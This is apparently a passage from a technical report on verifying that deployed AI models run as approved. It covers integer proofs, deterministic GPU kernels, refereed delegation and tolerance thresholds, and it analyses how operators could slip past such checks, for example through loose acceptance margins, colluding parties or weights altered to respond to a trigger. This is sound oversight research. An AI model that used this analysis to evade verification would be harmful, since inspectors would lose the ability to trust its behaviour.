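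The integer version of Qwen3-32B also opened 527 of its 1,319 answers by thinking aloud, in the style of "Okay, let's see", while the BF16 version did so in 92. Answers in that style were right less often, and Solberg attributes most of the model's loss of accuracy on GSM8K to the change. Nobody had altered the prompts or retrained the model. An authority that approved the BF16 version would therefore have to test the integer version separately, including for behavior that Solberg's benchmarks don't cover, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests.

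On a sample of MMLU questions, Solberg measured the best answer's lead in score over the runner-up. The lead in the integer models typically differed from the lead in the floating-point models by 1.8 to 2.3, which explains why the integer models change so many choices. Cooper and colleagues found that moving between GPU types typically shifts the lead between tokens by 0.063, about thirty times less. The integer models still kept most answers the same, because the typical MMLU lead was between 5.6 and 8.3. Solberg has since improved the conversion of the Qwen3 models, so their errors may now be somewhat smaller.

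FlashProve's integer model seems closer to its original. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers report that the integer model's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% on another. They ran no task benchmarks, so the effect on the model's answers is unknown.

### Precision and what it costs to prove

Integer language models usually need more bits for activations than for weights. Yoon and colleagues tested nine models and found that with 8-bit weights, perplexity for most was no more than about 1.2 times the original's. With 8-bit activations, most models' perplexity rose more than tenfold, and most needed at least 12 or 14 bits to come close to the original.

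Sable uses 8-bit activations in its matrix products and loses only 2% to 8%, probably because it chooses steps at run time, separately for each row. Yoon and colleagues instead fixed one step for each whole tensor (a block of numbers such as a layer's output) before the model ran. They argue that proofs take much more computation when steps are chosen at run time. Sable's prover does have to show that every choice follows the rule, but this takes only a few extra lookups per row.

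Functions other than multiplication can degrade the model more. Yoon and colleagues replaced them with tables of 65,536 entries, and perplexity rose to 32 times the baseline on Qwen2.5-14B and about 1,500 times on Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the increase came from the table for 1/√x, which the model uses to rescale its activations. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, x ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so neighbouring entries were almost 1 apart, and 66% of the inputs mapped to the entry for zero. A table with 256 times as many entries brought perplexity back to the baseline. Sable doesn't need such a large table because it first brings x into a standard range.

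An operator could produce a valid proof for every run of the broken version of Qwen2.5-7B, even though its output would be close to nonsense. The proofs show only that the integer model computed its output correctly, so an inspector who accepts one needs separate evidence of how good the model is. Solberg agrees that anyone who deploys an integer model should report its accuracy against the original.

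Extra precision adds little proving time only while the numbers fit inside the proof system's prime. On the small GPT-2 models, Yoon and colleagues found that proving time hardly changed between 8 and 16 bits, but going from 65,536 to 16.8 million entries in two tables made proving take 2.6 times as long. In Sable, whose prime has only 31 bits, giving 12 bits to two quantities in the attention step would close 37% of the perplexity gap on Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg estimates that this would make proving take 1.3 times as long on 4,096 tokens and almost 1.7 times as long on 16,384. The remaining 63% comes from steps that Solberg hasn't identified.

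### Whole replies almost never match

Small differences per token add up over a reply. If the integer model agrees with BF16 at each position with probability 0.863, and positions are independent, the chance that they agree on all of 100 tokens is

0.863¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000004

or 4 in 10 million. Positions are not really independent, since some passages are predictable throughout and others are full of close calls. The agreement rate also comes from text that people wrote, and a model is usually surer of its next token in text that it generated itself. Real replies would probably match more often than the formula predicts. Even at 99% agreement, however, only 37% of 100-token replies would match, and fewer than 1% of 500-token replies.

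Ticong reports that FlashProve's developers took 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference and checked whether each token was the integer model's top choice. No reply passed at every position. The developers did not produce a full proof for each reply, but the result is about what the disagreement rates predict. If the models disagree on 6.8% of tokens, a 100-token reply would match about once in 1,100 attempts. Random sampling could cause the same failures, because FlashProve's proofs assume deterministic decoding, as Infobae notes, and a randomly drawn token is often not the top choice.

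A client who checked floating-point replies in this way would reject almost all honest ones. Clients could not tell from a rejection whether the provider had swapped the model, and they would soon learn to ignore rejections.

### Accepting tokens that are not the top choice

FlashProve's optional scoring rule handles stored replies by accepting tokens that score below the top choice. Such a rule has to allow for the normal gap between the integer and floating-point models, which is large. A rule that accepts any token scoring within 2 of the top score, roughly the error Solberg measured on MMLU, would accept any token at least 14% as probable as the top one. If two tokens qualify at each of 20 points in a reply, the operator can choose among about a million different replies and prove any of them. Two drones could likewise take opposite actions, each with a valid proof, if those actions scored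 within 2 of each other.

A loose rule also makes it hard to distinguish the correct model from a lower-precision copy. On Qwen2.5-32B, switching from BF16 to FP8 changes the top token at 4.5% of positions, and switching from BF16 to Sable's integer model changes it at 13.7%. A rule loose enough to accept BF16 replies checked against the integer model would probably accept FP8 replies too. It should still catch a provider that substitutes a much smaller model, because that model's tokens would often fall well outside the margin.

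### Serving the integer model

The proof covers the system people use only if the operator serves the integer model itself. Solberg responds to the accuracy gap by saying that an operator can do this, and the Sable project includes a serving program that reproduces the integer model bit for bit. GPUs are built for floating-point work, but floating-point hardware can add whole numbers without error if they are small enough. FP32 can exactly represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million. The serving program splits its attention sums so that no running total exceeds that limit and the GPU never has to round.

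Solberg timed the integer model against ordinary serving software running the same model on the same GPU. Each request had a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Tokens per second, one request | Tokens per second, 32 requests | Seconds until every request has its first token, 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable's integer model | 27.5 | 428.5 | 38.8 |
| FP8 | 25.3 | 542.0 | 14.6 |
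| BF16 | 21.0 | 269.7 | 23.2 |

With one request at a time, the integer model generates text slightly faster than FP8. With 32 requests at once, it generates text at 79% of the FP8 rate and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts, partly because it processes only two at a time. The whole batch takes about 77 seconds, compared with 45 for FP8. The comparison with BF16 is skewed in the integer model's favor, because BF16 weights take up so much memory that only about 19 requests could run at once.

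Sable's program takes 201 milliseconds per token for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B when it serves one request, about five times as long as for the dense Qwen3-32B, although each token uses only a tenth as many weights. Solberg attributes the slowdown to how the program multiplies by the selected weights, which suits long texts better than single tokens, so better engineering might remove much of it.

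This overhead is modest compared with that of proving, and serving the integer model is useful even when nobody asks for a proof, because any two devices that compute it correctly give the same answers, whatever their GPUs. However, the integer model is slightly less accurate and needs its own safety tests, so an operator whose BF16 model is already approved may well prefer to prove the BF16 computation instead.

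### Proving floating-point arithmetic

Adding two floating-point numbers takes several steps, and a proof has to check each one. Decimal numbers with three significant digits show how it works. To add 9.87 × 10¹ and 4.56 × 10⁰:

1. The computer aligns the exponents by rewriting the smaller number as 0.456 × 10¹.
2. It adds the digits to get 10.326 × 10¹.
3. It normalizes the result, moving the point so that one digit stands before it: 1.0326 × 10².
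4. It rounds to three digits: 1.03 × 10².

A GPU does the same in binary. The addition in the second step is one operation modulo a prime, but the other steps depend on which number is larger, how far to shift and which way to round. Arithmetic modulo a prime has no built-in test for "larger than", so the prover has to supply extra values and lookups to justify each decision. The shortcut for matrix products works only if the additions don't round, so the proof must follow every multiplication and addition individually.

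Yoon and colleagues estimated the time needed to prove one token's pass through one of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 blocks, which are repeated groups of layers. They counted only the block's seven multiplications by weight matrices, which involve about 275 million multiplications of single numbers. An integer proof took 95.46 seconds. A floating-point proof would take 33.87 hours, nearly 1,300 times as long, and they estimated that floating-point proofs for all 48 blocks would take about 67 days. Floating-point proving also needed 73 to 139 times as much memory.

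Yoon and colleagues proved eight columns of each output and extrapolated the floating-point time to the full width. The ratio also compares two unrelated proof systems, a general floating-point circuit and DeepProve, a program built for neural networks, so part of the gap may come from better engineering on the integer side. On the other hand, the floating-point estimate leaves out attention scores, normalization and every other step that isn't a multiplication by weights. A better floating-point circuit would have to be hundreds of times as fast to change the conclusion.

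The other way to save work is to check only part of the computation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose this for the training of large models. Their design relies on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. They would add built-in operations for BF16 and FP32 so that the machine can check what the GPU actually computed. It works in four stages:

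1. During training, the GPU hashes several intermediate results in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots of the hash trees.
2. An auditor picks a training step to check.
3. The developer reruns that step on its own GPUs from stored weights and gives the intermediate results to the virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine confirms that these results match the published roots, then picks random entries and recomputes each one in BF16.

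The machine checks one entry of a matrix product by multiplying one row by one column. It can compute functions of a single BF16 number without approximation by using a table, because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values. With the slow circuit that Yoon and colleagues used, one entry of a 5,120-wide product would take about 2.4 seconds, so 100 random entries would take four minutes, compared with more than three hours for the whole product.

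Like random audits of a drone's decisions, these checks catch widespread cheating but can miss a single change. If 5% of the entries are wrong, 100 random checks have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If one entry out of 5,120 is wrong, the chance is only about 2%. Random checks therefore save little work when verifying a single decision.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not built the system. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list thirteen open problems. They think it is acceptable to prove an integer stand-in when a model only answers requests, but that the actual GPU operations matter in training. That may be right for a customer who wants to know roughly which model replied, but an inspector who compares two drones action by action cannot ignore how often the stand-in's outputs differ from the floating-point model's.

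### Two exact proofs with different answers

Even an exact and cheap floating-point proof wouldn't settle whether two devices agree. The composition argument assumes that both proofs concern the same function F. Floating-point results depend on the order of addition, so each device may have its own function:

y₁ = F₁(W, x, r)

y₂ = F₂(W, x, r)

Both statements can be true while y₁ and y₂ differ. If the two drones' kernels add the same numbers in different orders, they can get different totals, and each operator can prove its own. The inspector learns that both drones used the approved weights and followed their own rules, but not that they would choose the same action.

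The person who writes the proof system has to settle the order of additions in advance, because the circuit must list them one by one. With common kernels, the A100, the L40S and the H100 can split the same sum into different numbers of pieces, so a circuit that followed the A100's order would reject honest results from the H100 whenever the rounding came out differently. Solberg likewise argues that any proof of a floating-point run requires fixing the order of every sum first, which current kernels don't do.

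The undocumented rounding inside NVIDIA's tensor cores is a harder problem. A circuit can reproduce it only if researchers work out the rule by experiment, as the Hawkeye project did, and they may have to repeat the work for a new generation of chips. Software settings can also mislead the circuit's author. A proof system built for FP32 would reject an honest run if the kernel had silently used TF32.

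Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this requirement. Their auditor can check a rerun only if it reproduces the original bits, so the developer must force the GPUs to use fixed kernels. They put the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for training a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Fixed kernels make reruns repeatable on one type of GPU. If two drones have different chips, their operators would have to agree on one order of addition and one rounding rule, and each would need kernels that follow them on its own hardware.

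## Making different devices produce identical bits

Cooper and colleagues have written the ReproFuse kernels, which add numbers in the same order and round them by the same rule on three types of NVIDIA GPU. With kernels like these, an operator can keep using a floating-point model, and an inspector can check a run by repeating it on another device and comparing hashes of the results.

The approach relies on the IEEE 754 standard for FP32 arithmetic. Two chips that follow the standard can get different totals for a long sum only if they perform different steps or the same steps in a different order.

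ReproFuse improves on LayerCast, Yuan and colleagues' method for reducing differences between GPUs. LayerCast stores a model's weights in BF16 to save memory, converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before using it, and passes it to NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication. Two GPUs running LayerCast usually produce the same text, but this isn't guaranteed because the library still selects its own kernel on each GPU.

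### Four rules for the kernels

In a matrix multiplication, M is the number of input rows, N is the number of outputs for each row, and K is the number of products that the GPU adds up for each output. While a model generates text, M is the number of requests in the batch. ReproFuse follows four rules:

1. It uses only the standard fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once, and never the faster tensor cores.
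2. It does no tuning on the device. The kernel settings depend only on M, N and K, and the developers chose them once for all GPUs.
3. It splits every sum in the same way on every GPU. The number of segments depends only on K, and the GPU always adds the subtotals in the same order.
4. It gives each request the same result whatever else is in the batch. For batches of up to 64 requests, neither the settings nor the segments depend on M.

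Suppose a sum has 4,096 products and the third rule prescribes four segments. One program on the GPU adds products 1 to 1,024 in order, another adds products 1,025 to 2,048, and so on. A second kernel then adds the four subtotals in segment order, regardless of which program finished first.

When Cooper and colleagues dropped the second rule but followed the others, 72 combinations of settings for text generation produced only four different outputs, because little besides the number of segments affected the order of addition. They still included the rule because they had observed this in only one version of Triton, and a later version might behave differently. A program that tunes for speed would also break the first rule if allowed to. When the less precise TF32 format was available, the program selected it in 26 of 27 cases.

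These rules guarantee identical results for every input if the chip follows the standard and the compiler preserves the order of operations. Testing sample inputs cannot guarantee this for every input. The guarantee depends on those two conditions, which Cooper and colleagues support with documentation and tests.

### Results on three GPUs

The main test consisted of seven matrix multiplications, some with shapes typical of reading prompts and others with shapes typical of generating text. A CPU produced the inputs so that every GPU received the same bits. With ReproFuse, the A100, the L40S and the H100 gave identical results in all seven cases. With LayerCast, results differed between the A100 and the L40S in all seven cases, between the A100 and the H100 in four, and between the H100 and the L40S in five. Cooper and colleagues attribute the matches to both GPUs happening to select the same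 kernel.

Wherever LayerCast's results diverged, 88% to 99% of the output's elements differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. A different order of addition therefore changes almost every element of a large output, so seven cases are a more demanding test than they may seem. These cases would not reveal a difference that arises only for very unusual numbers.

Whole models are harder to match because ReproFuse replaces only the linear layers, which multiply by the weights. The serving software's own kernels still compute attention, normalization and the choice of token. But when the researchers ran three models on four sets of problems, the texts matched on all three GPUs in 11 of the 12 combinations, compared with 7 for LayerCast. In the remaining combination, one maths problem produced a different text. A difference of about 0.00000006 arose in the first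 attention layer on the H100 and grew through the later layers, until two tokens had exactly equal scores on the H100, while one of them led by 0.000004 on the other two GPUs. Only one of 381,426 tokens changed, and the model's final answer stayed the same.

The scores behind the texts matched far less often. The A100 and the L40S computed exactly the same lead for the top token at 98.4% of positions, but the H100 matched them at only 9.6%. The result of an inspection therefore depends on what the inspector hashes. Even with two honest operators, hashes of the text from an A100 and an H100 would match on almost every problem, while hashes of the scores would differ on almost every reply.

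### Speed

LayerCast writes a temporary FP32 copy of each weight matrix to the GPU's main memory, so the GPU reads 32 bits for every weight. ReproFuse reads the 16-bit weights and widens them inside the processor, which halves the weight data the GPU has to read. Reading weights usually limits the speed of text generation. Over whole sets of problems, ReproFuse was 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and the H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S, which has the slowest memory of the three.

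But LayerCast is a slow baseline. At typical matrix shapes, multiplication with the standard instruction took 2.4 times as long as with TF32 on the tensor cores for generating text, and 5.6 times as long for reading prompts. Ordinary BF16 serving also uses tensor cores, so switching from it to ReproFuse will probably reduce speed, especially on long prompts.

The ban on tuning usually causes only a small slowdown. For the shapes that the tested models use, the fixed settings were typically 1.4% slower than the best settings the researchers could find, and 21.9% slower in the worst case. For a small matrix that none of the models uses, they were at least 29 times slower.

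Batch invariance also holds only up to 64 rows. With 65, ReproFuse switches to its settings for prompts, and a request's result can change. Two operators who want matching results therefore have to agree to keep their batches at 64 requests or fewer. For batches of 65 to 128 requests, the prompt settings are also about three times as slow as tuned ones.

### Other deterministic kernels

A simpler way to fix the order is to add the terms of each sum from first to last. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a library called RepOps that does this. A matrix multiplication consists of three nested loops, over the rows of the output, over its columns and over the products in each sum. The GPU can run the first two loops in parallel, because each element of the output has its own sum. RepOps runs the third loop in order.

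RepOps covers every operation in the Llama models, including functions such as exponentials, while ReproFuse covers only linear layers. But running the third loop in order leaves much of the GPU idle when the matrices are small. Cooper and colleagues found that splitting the sums into ordered segments was 1.9 to 5.6 times as fast as not splitting them for most of the matrix shapes used in generating text.

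RepOps is therefore noticeably slower than the standard software. Arun and colleagues compared it with PyTorch, with both computing in FP32:

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, Llama with 1 billion weights | A100 | 58% |
| Inference, Llama with 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% |
| Training, Llama with 1 billion weights | A100 | 67% |
| Training, Llama with 1 billion weights | T4 | 374% |
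| Inference, Llama with 8 billion weights | A100 | 98% |
| Fine-tuning, Llama with 8 billion weights | A100 | 126% |

The paper's introduction says that large matrix multiplications take less than 30% longer, but its detailed measurements show about 35% on the T4 and 60% to 70% on the RTX 3090.

An operator who uses RepOps and one who uses ReproFuse would generally get different bits from the same weights, because the two libraries add numbers in different orders. Each library produces identical bits only across devices that use it, so the operators have to choose the same one before an inspector can compare their hashes.

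Operators can keep the tensor cores by using only one type of GPU. The cores of one GPU type round in the same undocumented way every time, so the kernels only have to keep the order of operations fixed. Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels work this way and compute in BF16. Cooper and colleagues report that these kernels slow matrix multiplication by about 20% and that their results still depend on the GPU type.

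*EigenAI*, a paper by the company Eigen Labs, describes the company's own service, in which each request names the GPU type, driver, software package, random seed and method of picking tokens. Anyone who checks the reply must use the same ones. Eigen Labs ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines and hashed the prompt, the scores and the tokens. All hashes matched across 10,000 runs, and tests with different batch sizes and with other programs running on the GPU also produced no differences. Replies took 1.8% longer than with NVIDIA's library.

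When Eigen Labs compared an A100 with an H100, no hashes matched. The hashes included scores that differed by only about 0.0000001, so this result doesn't show how often the texts differed.

None of these projects has shown GPUs from two manufacturers producing the same bits for a whole model. ReproFuse's argument should apply to any chip that implements the standard instruction correctly, but Cooper and colleagues tested only NVIDIA GPUs. Arun and colleagues measured speed on four GPUs, also all from NVIDIA, but they have published a demonstration in which RepOps gives matching results for certain Llama models on a CPU and a GPU, which differ more in design than two brands of GPU do.

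### Copying another device's rounding

The operator can also keep its fast kernels while the inspector reproduces their rounding afterwards. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how NVIDIA's tensor cores add and wrote a program that adds the same way on a CPU.

For each element of its output, the basic tensor-core instruction adds 16 products to a running total. To find the order of these additions, the researchers chose groups of large numbers that cancelled to zero and made all the other numbers tiny. If the tiny numbers still contributed to the result, the hardware must have added the large group separately. They found that the A100 first adds the running total and the first eight products, then adds the last eight. The H100 adds all 17 numbers in one stage. Both chips cut off the digits that don't fit instead of rounding to the nearest value.

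Suppose the first two products are 1 and −1, the ninth is 2⁻²⁸ (about 0.000000004), and all the other numbers are zero. The A100 gets 0 in its first stage, adds 2⁻²⁸ in its second and returns the correct total. The H100 lines up all the numbers with the largest, 1, and has room for only about 25 binary digits, so it cuts off 2⁻²⁸ and returns 0.

The CPU program matched the GPUs on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices that the researchers tried. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple laptop processor. At that speed, repeating the multiplications by weights in Qwen2.5-14B would take about ten seconds per token, based on the operation counts of Yoon and colleagues. An inspector could check a single decision this way, but checking a request with 4,000 tokens in its prompt and reply would take about 11 hours.

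Badash and colleagues have not yet run a whole model. An inspector would need to know which kernel the operator ran as well as which GPU, because NVIDIA's library can split the same sum in different ways. Badash and colleagues say that knowing the GPU is enough, but their tests compared the program with kernels they had written themselves.

Using Hawkeye, an inspector with a CPU could compute what an A100-type chip in one drone and an H100-type chip in another would do with the same input. The inspector could then learn whether the chips agree without owning either one, but Hawkeye doesn't remove any differences between them.

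*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an earlier method for checking a company that trains a model for a client. The company computes each layer in 64-bit precision, rounds the result to FP32, and shares its rounding decisions with an auditor, who repeats the computation and rounding on a different GPU. The two GPUs' 64-bit results differ only in the last few bits, so rounding to FP32 usually removes the difference.

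Rounding fails to remove the difference between two devices' results when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to four decimal places, and the company gets 0.12345001 while the auditor gets 0.12344999. The company rounds up to 0.1235 and the auditor rounds down to 0.1234. To prevent this, the company records that it rounded up, and the auditor uses that record to round up too.

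However, the auditor must not copy every rounding direction. If the company gets 0.12339999 and the auditor gets 0.12340001, both should round to 0.1234. The company rounds up, but if the auditor also rounded up, it would get 0.1235. The company therefore records a direction only when its result is far enough from the nearest permitted value.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuned a language model with 117 million, and got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the company and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed records were about 20 MB per training step for the language model and up to 96 MB for the image classifier. The auditor corrected at most about 25 values per step, so it needed almost none of this data, but nobody could predict which values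 those would be.

Arun and colleagues object that the method assumes the differences between GPUs are always small enough for the extra digits to absorb, which nothing guarantees. The method also lets a dishonest company push any value by one FP32 step and still match the auditor's result. As Srivastava and colleagues define the correction, the auditor follows a recorded direction without checking whether the value was really close to a boundary.

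### The dispute over what determinism costs

The methods differ widely in what they cost and in which devices they bring into agreement:

| Method | Results that match | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| ReproFuse | Linear layers on the A100, L40S and H100 | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
| RepOps | Any devices that follow the FP32 standard, by design | Llama inference takes 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as with PyTorch in FP32 |
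| Thinking Machines' kernels | GPUs of one type at different batch sizes | Matrix multiplication is about 20% slower |
| EigenAI | GPUs of one type | Replies take 1.8% longer |
| Recorded rounding decisions | Training on three older NVIDIA GPUs | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the company has to store the records |
| Hawkeye | A CPU and the tensor cores it imitates | Almost nothing for the operator, about ten seconds per token for the inspector |

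People who want to check AI systems by re-execution disagree about whether the overhead is acceptable for operators. Supporters argue that determinism already adds little overhead, because some developers use deterministic kernels in production. The published figures for a single GPU type support this. Eigen Labs reports 1.8% overhead, and although it was testing its own product with batches of eight requests, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report similarly low figures for training on H100s. Matching different GPU types adds more overhead, mainly because the operator can no longer use the tensor cores.

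Critics reply that keeping the whole system deterministic is a bigger problem than lost speed. For two runs to match in every bit, the framework, the mathematical libraries, the compiler, every custom kernel and the communication between GPUs must all be deterministic. An update to any of them can change the results without warning, so an operator must either freeze all its software or repeat its tests after every update. Operators who find this too burdensome may move their work to computers that nobody checks.

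The experiments partly support the critics. ReproFuse makes the largest part of the computation reproducible, but an attention kernel that it doesn't control still changed a token. Eigen Labs traced some differences to faulty memory chips and now requires error-correcting memory. Its system still depends partly on NVIDIA code that outsiders cannot inspect. RepOps works only when each device has a single GPU. Large models need several GPUs, which add up partial results, so their developers would also have to fix the order of those additions.

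The burden also depends on the deployment. A drone may run one approved model on one chip for years, and its operator may need new approval for any change anyway, so freezing the software adds little work. A company that updates its servers every week would have to repeat its tests after each update.

One possible compromise is to provide deterministic output only when a client asks for it. Cooper and colleagues describe LLM-42, a system that generates text with fast kernels and regularly checks it against a slower deterministic replay. If the two differ, the system goes back and corrects the text. LLM-42 works only within one GPU type.

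### Finding out who is wrong

Once honest devices always produce the same bits, a mismatch means that at least one party made a mistake or cheated. In refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described in 2013, several parties run the same computation. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power repeats one small step to find out who is wrong.

Verde applies this idea to neural networks. Arun and colleagues explain it for training, where each party regularly saves the state of the model and hashes it:

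1. The parties send the referee the hash of their final result. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. If they don't, the parties send the hashes of their saved states, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
3. The parties rerun only the stretch of training just before that point, saving states more often. They repeat this until the referee has found the first training step with different results.
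4. For that step, the parties send a hash for every operation in the network, in a fixed order. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ.
5. Both parties reveal their records of that operation, and the referee decides which one is wrong.

The reruns are short. If the parties save 20 states at each stage, they repeat at most

1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … = 1/19

of the training, or about 5%. With 100 states they repeat about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion weights the saved states take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

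Arun and colleagues say the protocol also works for inference. Suppose two operators disagree about a 512-token reply. Each can hash its scores after every token and send all 512 hashes, which total only 16 KB. If the hashes first differ at token 300, the referee needs to examine only the operations that produced that token.

In the last step, the referee's task depends on how the two records differ:

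- If the operations are different, the referee compares them with the agreed model. This exposes an operator who skipped a layer to save time.
- If the inputs are different and should come from the weights, the referee asks each party for the path that links its input to the agreed hash tree. Only the party with the right weights can supply one. This exposes a drone whose operator altered the weights so that it would react to a trigger pattern.
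- If the inputs are different and come from an earlier operation, the referee looks up that operation's output. Both parties agree on it, because their records match up to that point.
- If the operations and inputs are the same but the outputs are different, the referee repeats the operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model.

The protocol requires honest operators to produce identical bits. If two honest operators used ordinary kernels on an A100 and an H100, their records would probably differ at one of the first matrix multiplications. The referee would repeat that multiplication and reject at least one operator's result, although neither had cheated. Arun and colleagues therefore built RepOps as well as Verde.

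Verde requires at least two parties to do the same work, so it at least doubles the computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that with RepOps the total is still less than ten times the computation of an ordinary run, and in 2025 they compared this with proofs that required at least 10,000 times as much. Solberg's Sable has since narrowed the gap, taking 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run as to compute it. Sable's proof also lets an inspector verify a run that nobody else has repeated.

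Verde guarantees that the referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one party is honest, however many others lie. If all the parties are dishonest and disagree, the referee rejects all but one of them and accepts the last one's false result. If they all give the same false answer, the referee has no dispute to settle. An operator who controls both drones could easily arrange that, so an inspector needs an independent party to repeat the runs. That party needs the weights, which the operator may want to keep secret.

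*EigenAI* handles secrecy by encrypting the records and repeating disputed runs inside protected hardware. A committee, rather than a referee, repeats the whole run and votes on whether the result matches. Unless at least two thirds of the committee confirm the disputed result, the operator loses money it deposited in advance. This rule assumes that honest parties hold at least two thirds of the deposits behind the committee. If slightly more than a third of the committee lied, they could have an honest operator punished.

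The deposit is meant to make cheating unprofitable. If an operator gains G by cheating, loses a deposit S when caught, and is caught with probability π, cheating loses money on average when

(1 − π)G < πS, or π > G/(G + S)

For a gain of $1,000 and a deposit of $100,000, a 1% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. For a gain of $1 million and the same deposit, the chance would have to exceed 91%. Deposits may therefore deter a provider that saves a little money on each reply by running a cheaper model, but they will do little to deter a drone operator who expects to gain far more from one hidden action.

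## Accepting small differences: tolerance bounds and statistical tests

An inspector can accept any result close enough to a reference run instead of requiring identical bits. Operators can then keep their own GPUs and kernels, but the inspector has to choose a limit on the difference. If the limit is too tight, honest runs fail, and if it is too loose, a dishonest operator can change the result and still pass.

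### The largest error that rounding can cause

*TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2026) checks neural networks using a standard bound from numerical analysis on the error in a long sum. The bound assumes that every addition or multiplication returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is an unknown rounding error no larger than the rounding unit u. For FP32, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006.

Take a sum of three products, added from left to right. The computer gets

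((x₁y₁(1 + δ₁) + x₂y₂(1 + δ₂))(1 + δ₃) + x₃y₃(1 + δ₄))(1 + δ₅)

The first product picks up three error factors, one from its own multiplication and two from the additions. In a sum of n products, each one picks up at most n factors, in whatever order the computer adds them. The relative error in each product is therefore at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. Since 1 + u is smaller than 1/(1 − u), and (1 − u)ⁿ is at least 1 − nu,

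(1 + u)ⁿ − 1 ≤ 1/(1 − nu) − 1 = nu/(1 − nu)

Adding up the errors in all the products gives

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × (|x₁y₁| + |x₂y₂| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

With n = 4,096 and u = 2⁻²⁴, the bound's leading factor is about 0.00024. The bound covers every order of addition, so an inspector doesn't need to know which kernel either device used. Two honest devices can differ by at most twice the bound.

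The bound is usually far larger than the real error, for two reasons. First, it assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction, whereas real errors mostly cancel. If they behave like independent random numbers, the factor shrinks to about 4u√n with 99.93% confidence. For 4,096 terms that is 0.000015, or 16 times smaller. Second, the bound depends on the absolute values of the products, so it doesn't shrink when the products themselves cancel. For example, 4,096 products of size about 1 with random signs typically sum to about 64, but their absolute values add up to 4,096, so the bound allows an error of 1. Each addition works on a running total of at most about 64, so it adds an error of at most about 0.000004. If those errors are random, they combine to about 0.0002, thousands of times less than the bound.

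The bound requires n × u to be below 1. A chip that kept its running totals in BF16, where u is 2⁻⁸, would reach that limit at 256 terms. The derivation also assumes that the chip follows the standard and rounds to the nearest value, which the tensor cores on the A100 and H100 don't do. Yao and colleagues therefore run their models in FP32 with the TF32 shortcut turned off.

### Thresholds for each operation

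Applying the bound to a whole network would be hopeless, because each layer would have to allow for the worst errors of all the layers before it. TAO instead narrows a disagreement down to one operation and applies a limit there. It works in four stages:

1. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights, to the list of operations and to an error threshold for each operation.
2. The operator runs the model on its own GPU and posts a commitment to the input and output. Anyone with the weights can rerun the model and challenge the result within a fixed time.
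3. After a challenge, the operator cuts the list of operations into slices and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger recomputes the slices and picks the first one whose output exceeds the threshold. They repeat this until one operation is left, with inputs that both sides accept.
4. If the operator's output for that operation breaks the worst-case bound, the operator loses its deposit. If it doesn't, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output meets the tighter threshold.

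This is refereed delegation with a tolerance instead of an exact comparison. Yao and colleagues set the thresholds by running each model on 50 inputs and four types of NVIDIA GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For each operation, they compared the outputs of every pair of GPUs number by number and recorded how the differences were distributed, from the smallest 1% to the largest. At each point in the distribution, they took the largest difference over all pairs and inputs and multiplied it by 3 for safety. Because the threshold covers the whole distribution, an operator can't make every number in an output as wrong as the worst number from an honest run.

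Yao and colleagues tested TAO on an image classifier, a text classifier, an image generator and the language model Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, results from honest GPUs mostly differed by 0.000001 to 0.00001, while the worst-case bounds were mostly 0.001 to 0.01. A dispute over a Qwen3-8B run took 13 rounds when the operator halved the list each round. Across the four models, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of one full run.

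The settings TAO needs made Qwen3-8B only 0.3% slower. But this figure seems to compare two FP32 runs, so an operator who normally uses BF16 would also lose speed by switching to FP32. Challengers need the weights and about as much computing power as the operator, so TAO suits open-weight models better than secret ones.

TAO raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs on each of three models. By the usual statistical bound, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. The rate could be higher on hardware that was not included in the calibration. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a new GPU, kernel or library version may push honest results outside the thresholds, and they propose to settle such cases by adjudication and then update the thresholds.

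False alarms also limit what a deposit can achieve. In TAO's analysis, a deposit S deters an operator from running a cheaper model when

S > saving / (d − ε)

where d is the chance of catching a cheater and ε is the chance of punishing an honest operator. If d is 5% and ε is 0.3%, the deposit has to be at least 21 times what the operator saves on a request. If ε rises to 5%, no deposit works, because honest operators lose their money as often as cheats do.

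### Comparing a reply with a trusted run

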